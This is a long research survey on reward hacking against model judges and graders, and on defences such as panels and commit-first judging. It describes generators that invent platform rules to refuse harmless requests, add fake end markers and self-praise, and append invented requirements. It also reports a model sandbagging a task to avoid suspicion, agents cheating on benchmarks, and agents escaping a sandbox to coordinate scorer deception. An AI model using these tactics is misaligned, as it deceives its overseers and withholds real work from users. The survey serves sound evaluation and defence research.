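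With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the generators again earned nearly full marks from the training judge, but the reference judge's scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. (A reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters was too weak to have this effect, and the reference judge's scores eventually fell, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.) Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the rise in both scores did not reflect real improvement.

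### What earned the high scores

The Llama generator trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. Asked for a harmless essay on self-improvement, it refused, citing a nonexistent platform rule against writing essays. It then added text suggesting that the response had ended, then an assessment praising the refusal. Next it stated the invented rule, worded to match the user's request, and added more assurances that the response had complied with it. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the 100 examples they inspected by hand.

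The strategy probably works because refusing is sometimes the right answer. The judge's criteria included harmlessness as well as helpfulness and accuracy, and a polite refusal of a forbidden request can deserve full marks. The generator only has to supply the premise that the request is forbidden. A judge reads its own instructions, the user's request and the generator's output as one stretch of text, so it can mistake a rule in the output for a rule from the operator. In a judgement that the paper prints in full, gpt-oss-120b wrote that the policy disallowed the essay and that it saw no adversarial content, and gave a score of 9.

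For a model with 8 billion parameters, inventing a rule is also an easier way to score a 9 than writing an excellent essay. It works on nearly any prompt, which may explain the sudden rise. Training cannot reinforce the combination until the generator happens to produce it, but after that it earns high scores across prompts. Liu and colleagues likewise interpret the steep rise as the discovery of an effective strategy after enough exploration.

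### The same outputs on a public benchmark

To see whether the strategy would work elsewhere, the researchers ran the Llama generator on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. The prompts, judge and scoring format all differed from those in training. Against a baseline of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the generator scored 89.6% on creative writing, just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). On the benchmark's hard prompts, which depend less on taste, it scored 39.1%, about the same as Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen generators did not do as well, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the original models.

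A variant of the experiment closed the gap on hard prompts. The training judge compared outputs in pairs, and each output's reward was the share it beat of the seven other outputs for the same prompt. The extra comparisons made training take about six times as long, so the researchers tried only one generator and one size of judge. With a reasoning judge, the Llama generator reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%.

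The generator's strategy changed with the format, since an output can win a comparison by making the other one look worse. The generator learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met and the competing answer did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. The generator also kept using false end markers and self-praise. These scores already include style control, which does not adjust for invented requirements. Without style control, the generator won more than 95% of its comparisons.

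The strategy was shown to transfer only between two OpenAI judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. It may not transfer as well to another company's judge, and GPT-4.1 is by now an old model. More generally, a leaderboard entry can look excellent while its outputs are useless to the people who asked for them, a problem that a person would have noticed here after reading ten outputs.

### Repairs to the judge's prompt

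A pipeline owner who found such outputs would probably first add a warning to the judge's instructions. Liu and colleagues had done that before the main experiment, because generators in their pilot runs had tried similar things. The judge's prompt included a rule against adversarial outputs and used special markers to separate the answer from the instructions.

After seeing the new strategy, the researchers changed the prompt's format, content and structure, described the pattern they wanted the judge to catch, and added rules to the system prompt. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, still failed to detect the pattern after several attempts, even though OpenAI had trained it to resist injected instructions and to rank the system prompt above other text. Another wording might have worked, but a generator in training would continue to adapt to the reworded judge, so a prompt that stops its current outputs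 may not stop those it produces over the next thousand steps.

### Agreement on a test set

Before using a training judge, developers usually check how well it agrees with people or with a stronger judge on a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues did this with 738 answers and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which accounts for how far apart two scores are. An alpha of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. They also varied how they built the judges.

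| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Generators' results with the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better than short reasoning, worse than long |
| 8B, reasoning not copied from the reference judge | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
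| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge barely predicts the outcome of training a generator against it. The judge at the top of the table had rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt, and generators still learned to exploit it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge less often than the two 14-billion-parameter judges did, yet its generators earned far higher scores from the reference judge. Reasoning length also made a clear difference across the short, medium and long settings, which averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens.

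A test set contains ordinary answers, written by models that never trained against the judge, while training searches for answers the judge overrates. Suppose a judge gives full marks to one odd kind of answer, which an untrained generator writes once in 1,000 attempts. A random sample of 738 answers then has a 48% chance of containing none, and one or two would hardly change the agreement figure. During training, the generator writes at least a thousand outputs per step, so it produces an odd answer about once per step from the start. Each time, the answer gets full marks and becomes a little more likely.

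This explains why agreement is a poor guide, but not why the reference judge approved of one group of generators and rejected the other. The most plausible reason is that the two groups exploited different errors. A judge trained only on final scores makes mistakes that the reference judge doesn't, so the reference judge rejects output that exploits them. A judge trained to copy the reference judge's reasoning also copies its errors, so output that exploits those errors fools the reference judge too.

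The comparisons between judges fit this account. When the researchers left out the copied reasoning and trained the judge by reinforcement learning alone, generators again produced outputs that only the training judge scored highly. Shorter copied reasoning also led to lower scores from the reference judge. Liu and colleagues conclude more cautiously that a reasoning judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to be effective. But if the account is right, a reference judge whose reasoning was used to train the training judge may miss the outputs a held-out check is meant to catch, because the two judges share lineage.

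### Does the model aim at its grader?

The Llama generator wrote text that was useful only to a judge, but a model can hack its reward without any concept of a judge. A model that did have one would be a different kind of problem, because it could look for weaknesses in any judge that graded it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. "Grader" here means any automated scoring process, such as unit tests, so the term is broader than "judge".

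Reward-seeking is hard to observe, because a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developer intended act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed by fine-tuning two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, meeting transcripts and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing a list in Python and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. None of the documents describes how an AI model behaves, so the models had no example to imitate.

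The contrast between two parties is necessary. When the researchers taught a model only one party's preference, it tended to assume that everyone else shared it. With opposed preferences, the model has to side with somebody. If R is the rate at which a model shows feature f, G is the grader and D is the other party, the measure is

Δ = logit R(G wants f, D does not) − logit R(D wants f, G does not).

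The logit of a rate p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which keeps the measure usable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party each time.

They then applied it to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. The features were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the pull towards the grader grew from early to late in the run, though the trend was stronger on some evaluations than others. When the documents instead set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed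 little.

In a second test, with higher stakes, the model promised a supervisor it would be honest and then could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column applies the formula to the published rates. Changing what the documents said about the grader changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about two at the early checkpoint and almost 70 at the late one. In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late checkpoint was mostly acting against what it had learned about its developer's wishes. It had broken promises at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents,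 so the documents did not teach it to break them. It mostly stopped when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty.

Training a model to cheat seems to have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues also measured versions of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

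These figures describe training checkpoints and deliberately altered models on coding tasks, and none of these models is a released product. Højmark and colleagues also concede that the invented documents could favour one party in a way they had not thought of. But some models recalled the planted facts poorly in some environments, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

The same paper also collects less controlled evidence from other models. A monitor that reads internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 in which neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the model was using the representation. A Claude Mythos model that had gained access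 to the correct labels for a task submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. This last case is persuasion in the ordinary sense, because the model planned what a checker would believe.

### Varied training and flawed environments

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest why reward-seeking might grow with training. A trick such as citing an invented policy earns reward only where the judge accepts it. Working out what the grader rewards and then doing it succeeds almost everywhere, so this general strategy gains a larger advantage as training environments become more varied. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate by the end if training is diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires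 multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor. This is a hypothesis from a simplified model, but it is consistent with the direction of the o3 results.

If so, Liu and colleagues' experiment would be a poor place to look for reward-seeking, because each generator faced one fixed judge with one set of instructions, and a single habit was enough to earn high scores.

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (August 2026) trained a version of Claude in the worst training environments they could find, ones whose graders were easy to cheat. The model then cheated on many kinds of graded tasks. On tests of its conduct that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it did misbehave on such requests when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was plainly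 visible.

In the news report *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives a bleaker summary of Anthropic's August research, writing that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The two accounts are compatible if the serious misbehaviour appeared mainly where the model could see a grader. That offers little reassurance for a graded pipeline, where every output has a grader.

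Astral Codex Ten also relays a distinction from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. As the blog understands him, a model can hack an automatic grader such as a test script outright, but it can only flatter or game a grader that applies a rubric. A model might learn both skills, and studies of broken test scripts would then be weak evidence of how readily it flatters a model judge.

### How often current models cheat

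Some of the newest models rarely cheat when they can. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark that measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
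| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The spread is wide enough to show that current training does not inevitably produce heavy cheating. Differences between adjacent entries in the table mean less. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

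TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the company as saying that the target rate should be very close to zero, since agents encounter opportunities to cheat many times a day. If a rate of 0.8% held for every opportunity, an agent would have a 33% chance of cheating at least once in 50 opportunities.

The benchmark is less informative about persuasion than it looks. According to Faisal, it counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Neither Gray Swan's summary nor Faisal's account mentions a scenario in which a language model does the scoring, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private. A model that leaves test scripts alone might still write answers that flatter a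 judge, particularly if it learned to do so gradually from scores.

Reward hacking rates also depend heavily on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) collects several from earlier in the year. The independent evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of coding tasks, including by trying to steal the grading rubric. The software company Cursor used a model to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on another coding benchmark. The model classified 63% of the successful solutions as having come from looking up a known answer.

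The Cursor figure itself comes from a model judge, and Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspection and model judges can be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. The benchmark avoids this problem by planting exploits in its tasks and using a program to detect when an agent uses them. The resulting count is reliable, but it covers only the planted exploits.

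A model's rate can also be low because it recognises the test. Højmark and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 identifying a conflict between grader and user as a test and submitting the code that the user wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be weighed against evidence that the model notices evaluations. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is still meaningful. Whatever the reason, one model usually took the opportunities and the other rarely did, and the same difference may well appear in a pipeline where the model believes that somebody is checking.

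### Is the judge cooperating?

None of these studies shows a judge cooperating with a generator. A cooperating judge would recognise that an output is bad and pass it anyway, or at least adjust its standards to suit the generator. The judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment did not change while the generators trained on them, gained nothing from a high score, and received no message except the output. In its printed reasoning, gpt-oss-120b mistakes a false rule for a real one. Højmark and colleagues studied how a model responds to its beliefs about a grader, so their study had no second party that could have cooperated.

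The clearest coordination in this material was between generators. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer, which was not involved in the plan.

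## Would a second judge from another family catch the errors?

A pipeline owner who distrusts one judge can add judges from other model families and combine their verdicts. On work that already exists, such panels catch errors that a single judge misses. They do much worse against a generator that trains on a judge's verdicts, because the wrong answers it learns to write also convince judges that took no part in the training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured this on school mathematics and found that making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's helped far more than adding judges. Nobody planned the agreement between generator and judges in these experiments. It came from errors the models share and from the generator adapting to the judge, which did not adapt in return.

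### The case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 as a judge with a panel of three smaller models from different developers (Cohere's Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The panel agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did on three sets of factual questions. On one of them, chance-corrected agreement was 0.763 for the panel and 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much to run.

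Part of GPT-4's deficit came from its prompt. When the researchers told it not to overthink, its agreement rose to 0.725. Haiku alone reached 0.749, and on another set it did slightly better than the panel. The judges were also given the correct answer, so they mainly had to recognise it in different words. Verga and colleagues left mathematics and reasoning to later work.

Panels of judges from different developers are now common. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, gives three judges from three developers a reference solution and takes their median score. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of models from three developers because it needed more than 10,000 scores and could not get them all from doctors. The jury generally agreed well with expert panels but was consistently stricter. In both projects, the outputs were fixed before the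 judges saw them.

Judges from another family can also help when no reference answer is available. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and check one another's solutions. They measured a judge's usefulness by its verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points. If the judge instead accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 9 points.

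Checking answers helped most when the judge came from a different family and least when a model checked itself. Judges accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. Stronger models were better at checking other families' work but gained nothing extra from checking their own. Checking also helped more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where a judge needs much the same knowledge to check an answer as to give one.

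Adding more judges brings less than the head count suggests. For the nine judges described earlier, Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 2.18, and no number of similar judges could raise it above 2.6. By the same kind of calculation, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* puts ten open-weight judges at 3.51 independent ones. Even when all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% on one dataset, where its best member scored 71.8%, and 77.7% on another, where its best member scored 84.2%. A pipeline owner needs some known answers to find out which judge is the best, though, so a panel can still be a sensible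 choice for someone who has none.

### A check the judge never sees

None of these generators had adapted to a judge, but Zhou's did through self-play, in which a model trains on its own verdicts about its own answers. In each iteration, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. It then judged them without a reference answer, and its verdicts supplied the pairs for preference training.

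Zhou checked whether the verdicts were true by using a program to compare each final answer with the correct one. The correct answers never appeared in a prompt or influenced training. They are whole numbers, so there is little room for dispute about what counts as a match.

On the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the judge accepted as correct rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. Over five iterations, acceptance stayed near 0.9 and accuracy stayed flat.

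Zhou ran two controls to find the cause. In the first, the original, untrained judge scored the new answers on a subset of 128 test questions. Its false-positive rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the answers themselves had become more convincing, regardless of any change in the judge during training. In the second, the training method stayed the same but the reward came from the correct answers. The judge's verdicts then showed no inflation, and accuracy rose by about three points.

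The wrong answers that passed had a tidy structure and faulty arithmetic. They were shorter on average than the ones that had passed before training, so a correction for length would not have caught them.

### The judge–truth gap

The judge–truth gap is the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let A be the generator's accuracy, F the judge's false-positive rate and M its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − M of the correct answers and a share F of the wrong ones, so

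acceptance = A(1 − M) + (1 − A)F.

Subtracting A from both sides gives

gap = (1 − A)F − A × M.

In one of Zhou's runs, accuracy after training was about 0.20, the false-positive rate was 0.906, and the judge accepted 0.965 of the correct answers, so M was 0.035. The gap was therefore 0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 0.72. The gap averaged 0.735 over the three runs.

The gap cannot exceed 1 − A, because F cannot exceed 1 and M cannot fall below 0. A judge can't accept more than all of the answers, so if a generator makes few errors, the judge can inflate its score only slightly.

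| Generator and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, the same | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The large gaps appear only in the first two rows, where Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the generator answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. The experiment therefore simulates a generator working at the limit of its ability, not how these models normally do school mathematics.

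A large gap requires both low accuracy and a lenient judge. When Llama-3.1-8B was both generator and judge in the same loop, it started with a false-positive rate of only 0.13 and developed a smaller gap. Zhou proposes calculating a warning score before training by multiplying the false-positive rate by 1 − A, which gives the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. The score was about 0.51 for the main experiment.

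Training also removed most of the judge's value as a filter. Based on the published rates, 28% of the answers the judge accepted were correct before training, compared with 21% of all answers. After training, 21% of accepted answers and 20% of all answers were correct. The difference between these rates, which is the verifier gain Lu and colleagues propose, fell from about seven percentage points to one.

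### The same errors before other judges

Zhou then gave the answers from before and after training to judges that had played no part in it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Correct answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 96.9% |
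| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% | 63.8% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after the generator's training than before. The generator had never received a verdict from Llama or Gemma, so it can't have learned their particular weaknesses and had instead found errors that many models accept.

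Llama seems to have been the least affected, with a rise of only nine points, but it also rejected a third of the correct answers after training, up from a quarter before. A pipeline needs a judge that accepts correct answers much more often than wrong ones, and for Llama the difference between the two rates had shrunk to 8 points. Qwen3-14B, a larger relative of the generator, had the widest remaining difference, at 17 points. A bigger judge from the same family therefore did better here than a judge from either of the other two families, although none of them was good enough to rely on.

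### Why a unanimous panel still fails

The strictest way to combine judges is to accept an answer only if all of them do. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses this rule for database code because it suits deployments that put safety first. If judges erred independently, their false-positive rates would multiply, and the rule would accept far fewer wrong answers than a single judge would.

If the judges from the three families in Zhou's panel erred independently, the share of wrong answers passed by all three would be the product of their individual rates, 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 0.47. That is about 497 of the roughly 1,050 wrong answers. The real panel passed 581, or 55%. Llama alone would have passed 57%, so the other two judges rejected very few of the wrong answers that Llama passed. The panel's 55% was the lowest rate of the three runs, which averaged 65%.

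The difference between 497 and 581 measures how much the judges' errors overlap, which is the smaller part of the problem. Even fully independent judges with these error rates would have let almost half of the wrong answers through. Training had made the answers so convincing to each judge that multiplying their error rates no longer lowered the combined rate much.

Zhou explains both effects with a single quantity, the plausibility s of a wrong answer. Each judge i accepts a wrong answer with a probability qᵢ(s) that never falls as s rises. Given s, the judges decide independently. Under these assumptions,

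average of [q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s)] ≥ average of q₁(s) × average of q₂(s) × average of q₃(s).

The left side is the panel's false-positive rate, and the right side is what that rate would be if the judges erred independently. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Three judges will all accept 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%, of the wrong answers. Each judge has a false-positive rate of 50%, so if their errors were independent, all three would accept only 12.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, the panel accepts 72.9%.

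The argument covers any rule under which an extra vote to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection, including majority votes and averages with a cut-off. All such rules become more lenient as plausibility rises.

Its main assumption is that the judges respond to one common signal. Zhou's data support this only roughly, because the correlations between the judges' acceptances were moderate (0.29 to 0.38) and Llama's false-positive rate rose much less than the others'. The argument doesn't cover a panel with a member that checks something else, for instance by running the code or redoing the sum. That member could reject the answers that the other judges find plausible.

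### Fixed outputs and outputs under pressure

The same panel can therefore improve a benchmark and fail as a training signal. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* makes the reason precise for judges that give numerical scores. If each judge's error is the sum of a part that all the judges share and an independent part of its own, then for J judges

variance of the average error = shared variance + individual variance / J.

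If the judges' errors have a shared variance of 0.4 and an individual variance of 0.6, the error variance of their average score is 1 for one judge, 0.6 for three and 0.46 for ten. On fixed outputs this is an improvement, and most of the gain comes from the first few judges. But once the pipeline selects answers by the panel's score, it favours answers with a large positive error, and that error is mostly shared because averaging has removed most of the individual part.

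The owner also can't detect the shared part of the judges' error from the scores. If all the judges overrate an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the answer were better. Disagreement between judges reveals only the individual part of their error, so a panel that agrees closely may be accurate or may be uniformly wrong.

Panels still help somewhat under mild selection. When five judges chose among 32 answers to each school mathematics question, they picked a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and their scores overstated quality less. No scheme for weighting the judges clearly beat a plain average. The generator solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models.

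Training applies far more pressure than a choice among 32 answers. When Zhou used the unanimous panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. The panel's final figure is lower than the self-judge's 91%, but acceptance of wrong answers by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%, compared with 77% after training against the self-judge alone. A generator trained against three judges apparently learns errors that are more likely to be accepted by a fourth than the errors it learns from the self-judge alone.

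Replacing the self-judge with Llama reduced the gap after training from 0.61 to 0.40 on the same 128 questions. A judge from another family is therefore worth using in training, but it does not eliminate the gap.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, reached a similar result with a different method. Their reward was the probability that a judge would answer "yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. At first, a small Qwen model acting as its own judge went from about 30% to over 90% accuracy on GSM8K, about as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. Zhou's generator showed no such gain, probably because it could not write out its reasoning.

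When Rentschler and Roberts kept training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The generator had begun to repeat its final answer and add assertions that no other conclusion was logical. They then averaged the verdicts of four models from different families, one of which was the generator. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

### Answering before judging

Zhou told a judge to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the generator's answer when unsure. With that answer already in view, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" and a result before making any comparison, and the pipeline accepted the generator's answer only if it matched the judge's. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the generator's answer was still in the prompt.

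The explanation is anchoring, in which a judge that reads a worked answer first tends to follow it and find reasons why it is right. Zheng and colleagues' maths test had shown the same effect in GPT-4. Zhou's version also worked for a Llama judge, whose false-positive rate was 3.5%. Hiding the generator's answer completely gave almost the same result as committing first. On the full test set, the judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

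The method also worked as a training reward. In three runs, the judge solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The generator's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the method prevented the inflation but did not improve the generator's mathematics.

There is a simple bound on how often such a judge can be fooled. It accepts a wrong answer only if it has independently produced the same wrong answer, and for that it must be wrong itself. So

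false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy,

where the accuracy is measured on the questions that the generator got wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. The measured 1.2% is lower still because two wrong answers to a sum usually differ. The 71.9% from the first instruction is about ten times the limit, which shows that the judge had not really worked independently.

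The bound depends on independence as well as accuracy. A judge that is 30% accurate has a limit of 70%, which is too high to offer much protection. If the judge also makes the same mistakes as the generator, as related models often do, it may come close to that limit. Whenever the judge gets a problem wrong, it will usually reject a correct answer.

In the main experiment, the judge had an unusual advantage over the generator. Both were the same model, but it solved 93% of the problems as a judge and 21% as a generator, because Zhou had suppressed its reasoning when it generated answers. In an ordinary pipeline, if a generator gets four out of five problems wrong, the problems are probably too hard for its judge as well.

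### Code, and a judge that cannot solve the problem

Zhou's test on code removes this advantage and uses no training. Qwen3-1.7B, free to reason at length, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, and hidden tests determined which ones worked. The same model then judged the programs, and the pipeline kept one that the model accepted. The judge–truth gap rose from 0.20 with one program per problem to 0.588 with 16, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

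Committing first helped only the judges that could do the task.

| Judge | Gap with 16 programs, ordinary judging | Gap when the judge commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |

The small judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, so comparing programs against them made its verdicts slightly worse. The larger judge clearly improved, but a gap of 0.227 remained. A judge with 14 billion parameters had almost the same gap (0.225). Code is also harder to compare than a number, since two correct programs can look different.

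The wording of the instructions mattered as much as the choice of judge. Under a strict prompt, a Llama judge accepted too few of the selected programs, for a gap of −0.106. Under a more lenient prompt, the gap on the same programs was 0.722. With the strict prompt, the judge rejected nearly everything, including most of the working programs, so a test using only that prompt could wrongly suggest that a judge from another family solves the problem.

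Requiring all three judges to accept a program helped before any selection took place. Separately, the judges accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of the wrong programs, and all three accepted 16%. That is more than twice the 7% expected if their errors were independent, but well below the best single judge's 26%.

### A second generator

Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, in five runs that differed only in random seed. In three of them, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no real change in accuracy, and the gap grew from 0.41 to between 0.56 and 0.63. The other two runs showed no inflation. Such a loop therefore doesn't always lead to reward hacking, and a developer who tries it once and sees nothing wrong may have been lucky.

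A Qwen judge that solved the problems before grading them prevented the inflation in all three runs where Zhou tried it. Only two of those three seeds had shown inflation under ordinary judging, so the evidence is weaker than three successes would suggest. This judge could also reason and had up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judges had 256, so some of the improvement in this replication may come from the extra reasoning rather than from solving first.

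### Judges in widely used software

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, looked for the remedy in eight popular evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 default judge set-ups where it could apply used it. Nine had the judge reason step by step with the answer already in view, the version that failed in Zhou's experiment. Gozel traced all nine to one prompt through a typo they share.

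Gozel then tested one of these set-ups with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, and a search built each new round from the best-scoring programs. Hidden tests measured whether the programs worked. On a task to merge overlapping intervals, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another got a high score but failed the hidden tests. The winning program wrongly merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. When the judge committed to its own solution first, the number fell to zero in both runs.

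The remedy made the problem worse on a second task, reading durations written as text. The number of bad programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed input, and programs with the same fault matched it. In one of the two runs, the programs ended up exactly as accurate as the judge's solution.

As an inexpensive precaution, Gozel suggests having the judge solve a few tasks and running its solutions through hidden tests. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts. The smaller, cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three and wrongly accepted only 4 of 96 programs under ordinary judging. Neither model solved the duration task. Haiku was thus the better judge for the interval task, which its general ability would not have predicted. Opus's one success in three attempts also suggests that its perfect judging result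 on that task involved some luck, because it might have committed to a faulty solution on another attempt. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges. The study covers only four small tasks, and the generator solved two of them too easily to show anything.

### Answers that cannot be matched

The remedy works best when there is one right answer and a program can compare it with the judge's answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found the same limit for reference answers, which help when they give the only acceptable answer but do harm when they give one of many. A judge that commits to its own essay would probably mark down good essays that take a different approach. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but has not tried this.

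If some correct answers are known, another option is to show them to the judge. Rentschler and Roberts did this for a small share of the training questions. With answers to 10% of the questions, accuracy remained stable through the long training that had otherwise ended in collapse, and with 1% it fell only slightly. The generator presumably can't tell which questions have a known answer, so it loses reward on some of them if it merely learns to sound right. They tested this only on school mathematics, where the correct answer is enough to judge a response.

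For work with no such answers, a second model can argue against the first instead of voting alongside it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), from Google DeepMind, trains two copies of a model to argue before a weaker, fixed judge. The judge still decides based on what it reads, but one debater earns its reward by pointing out the other's mistakes.

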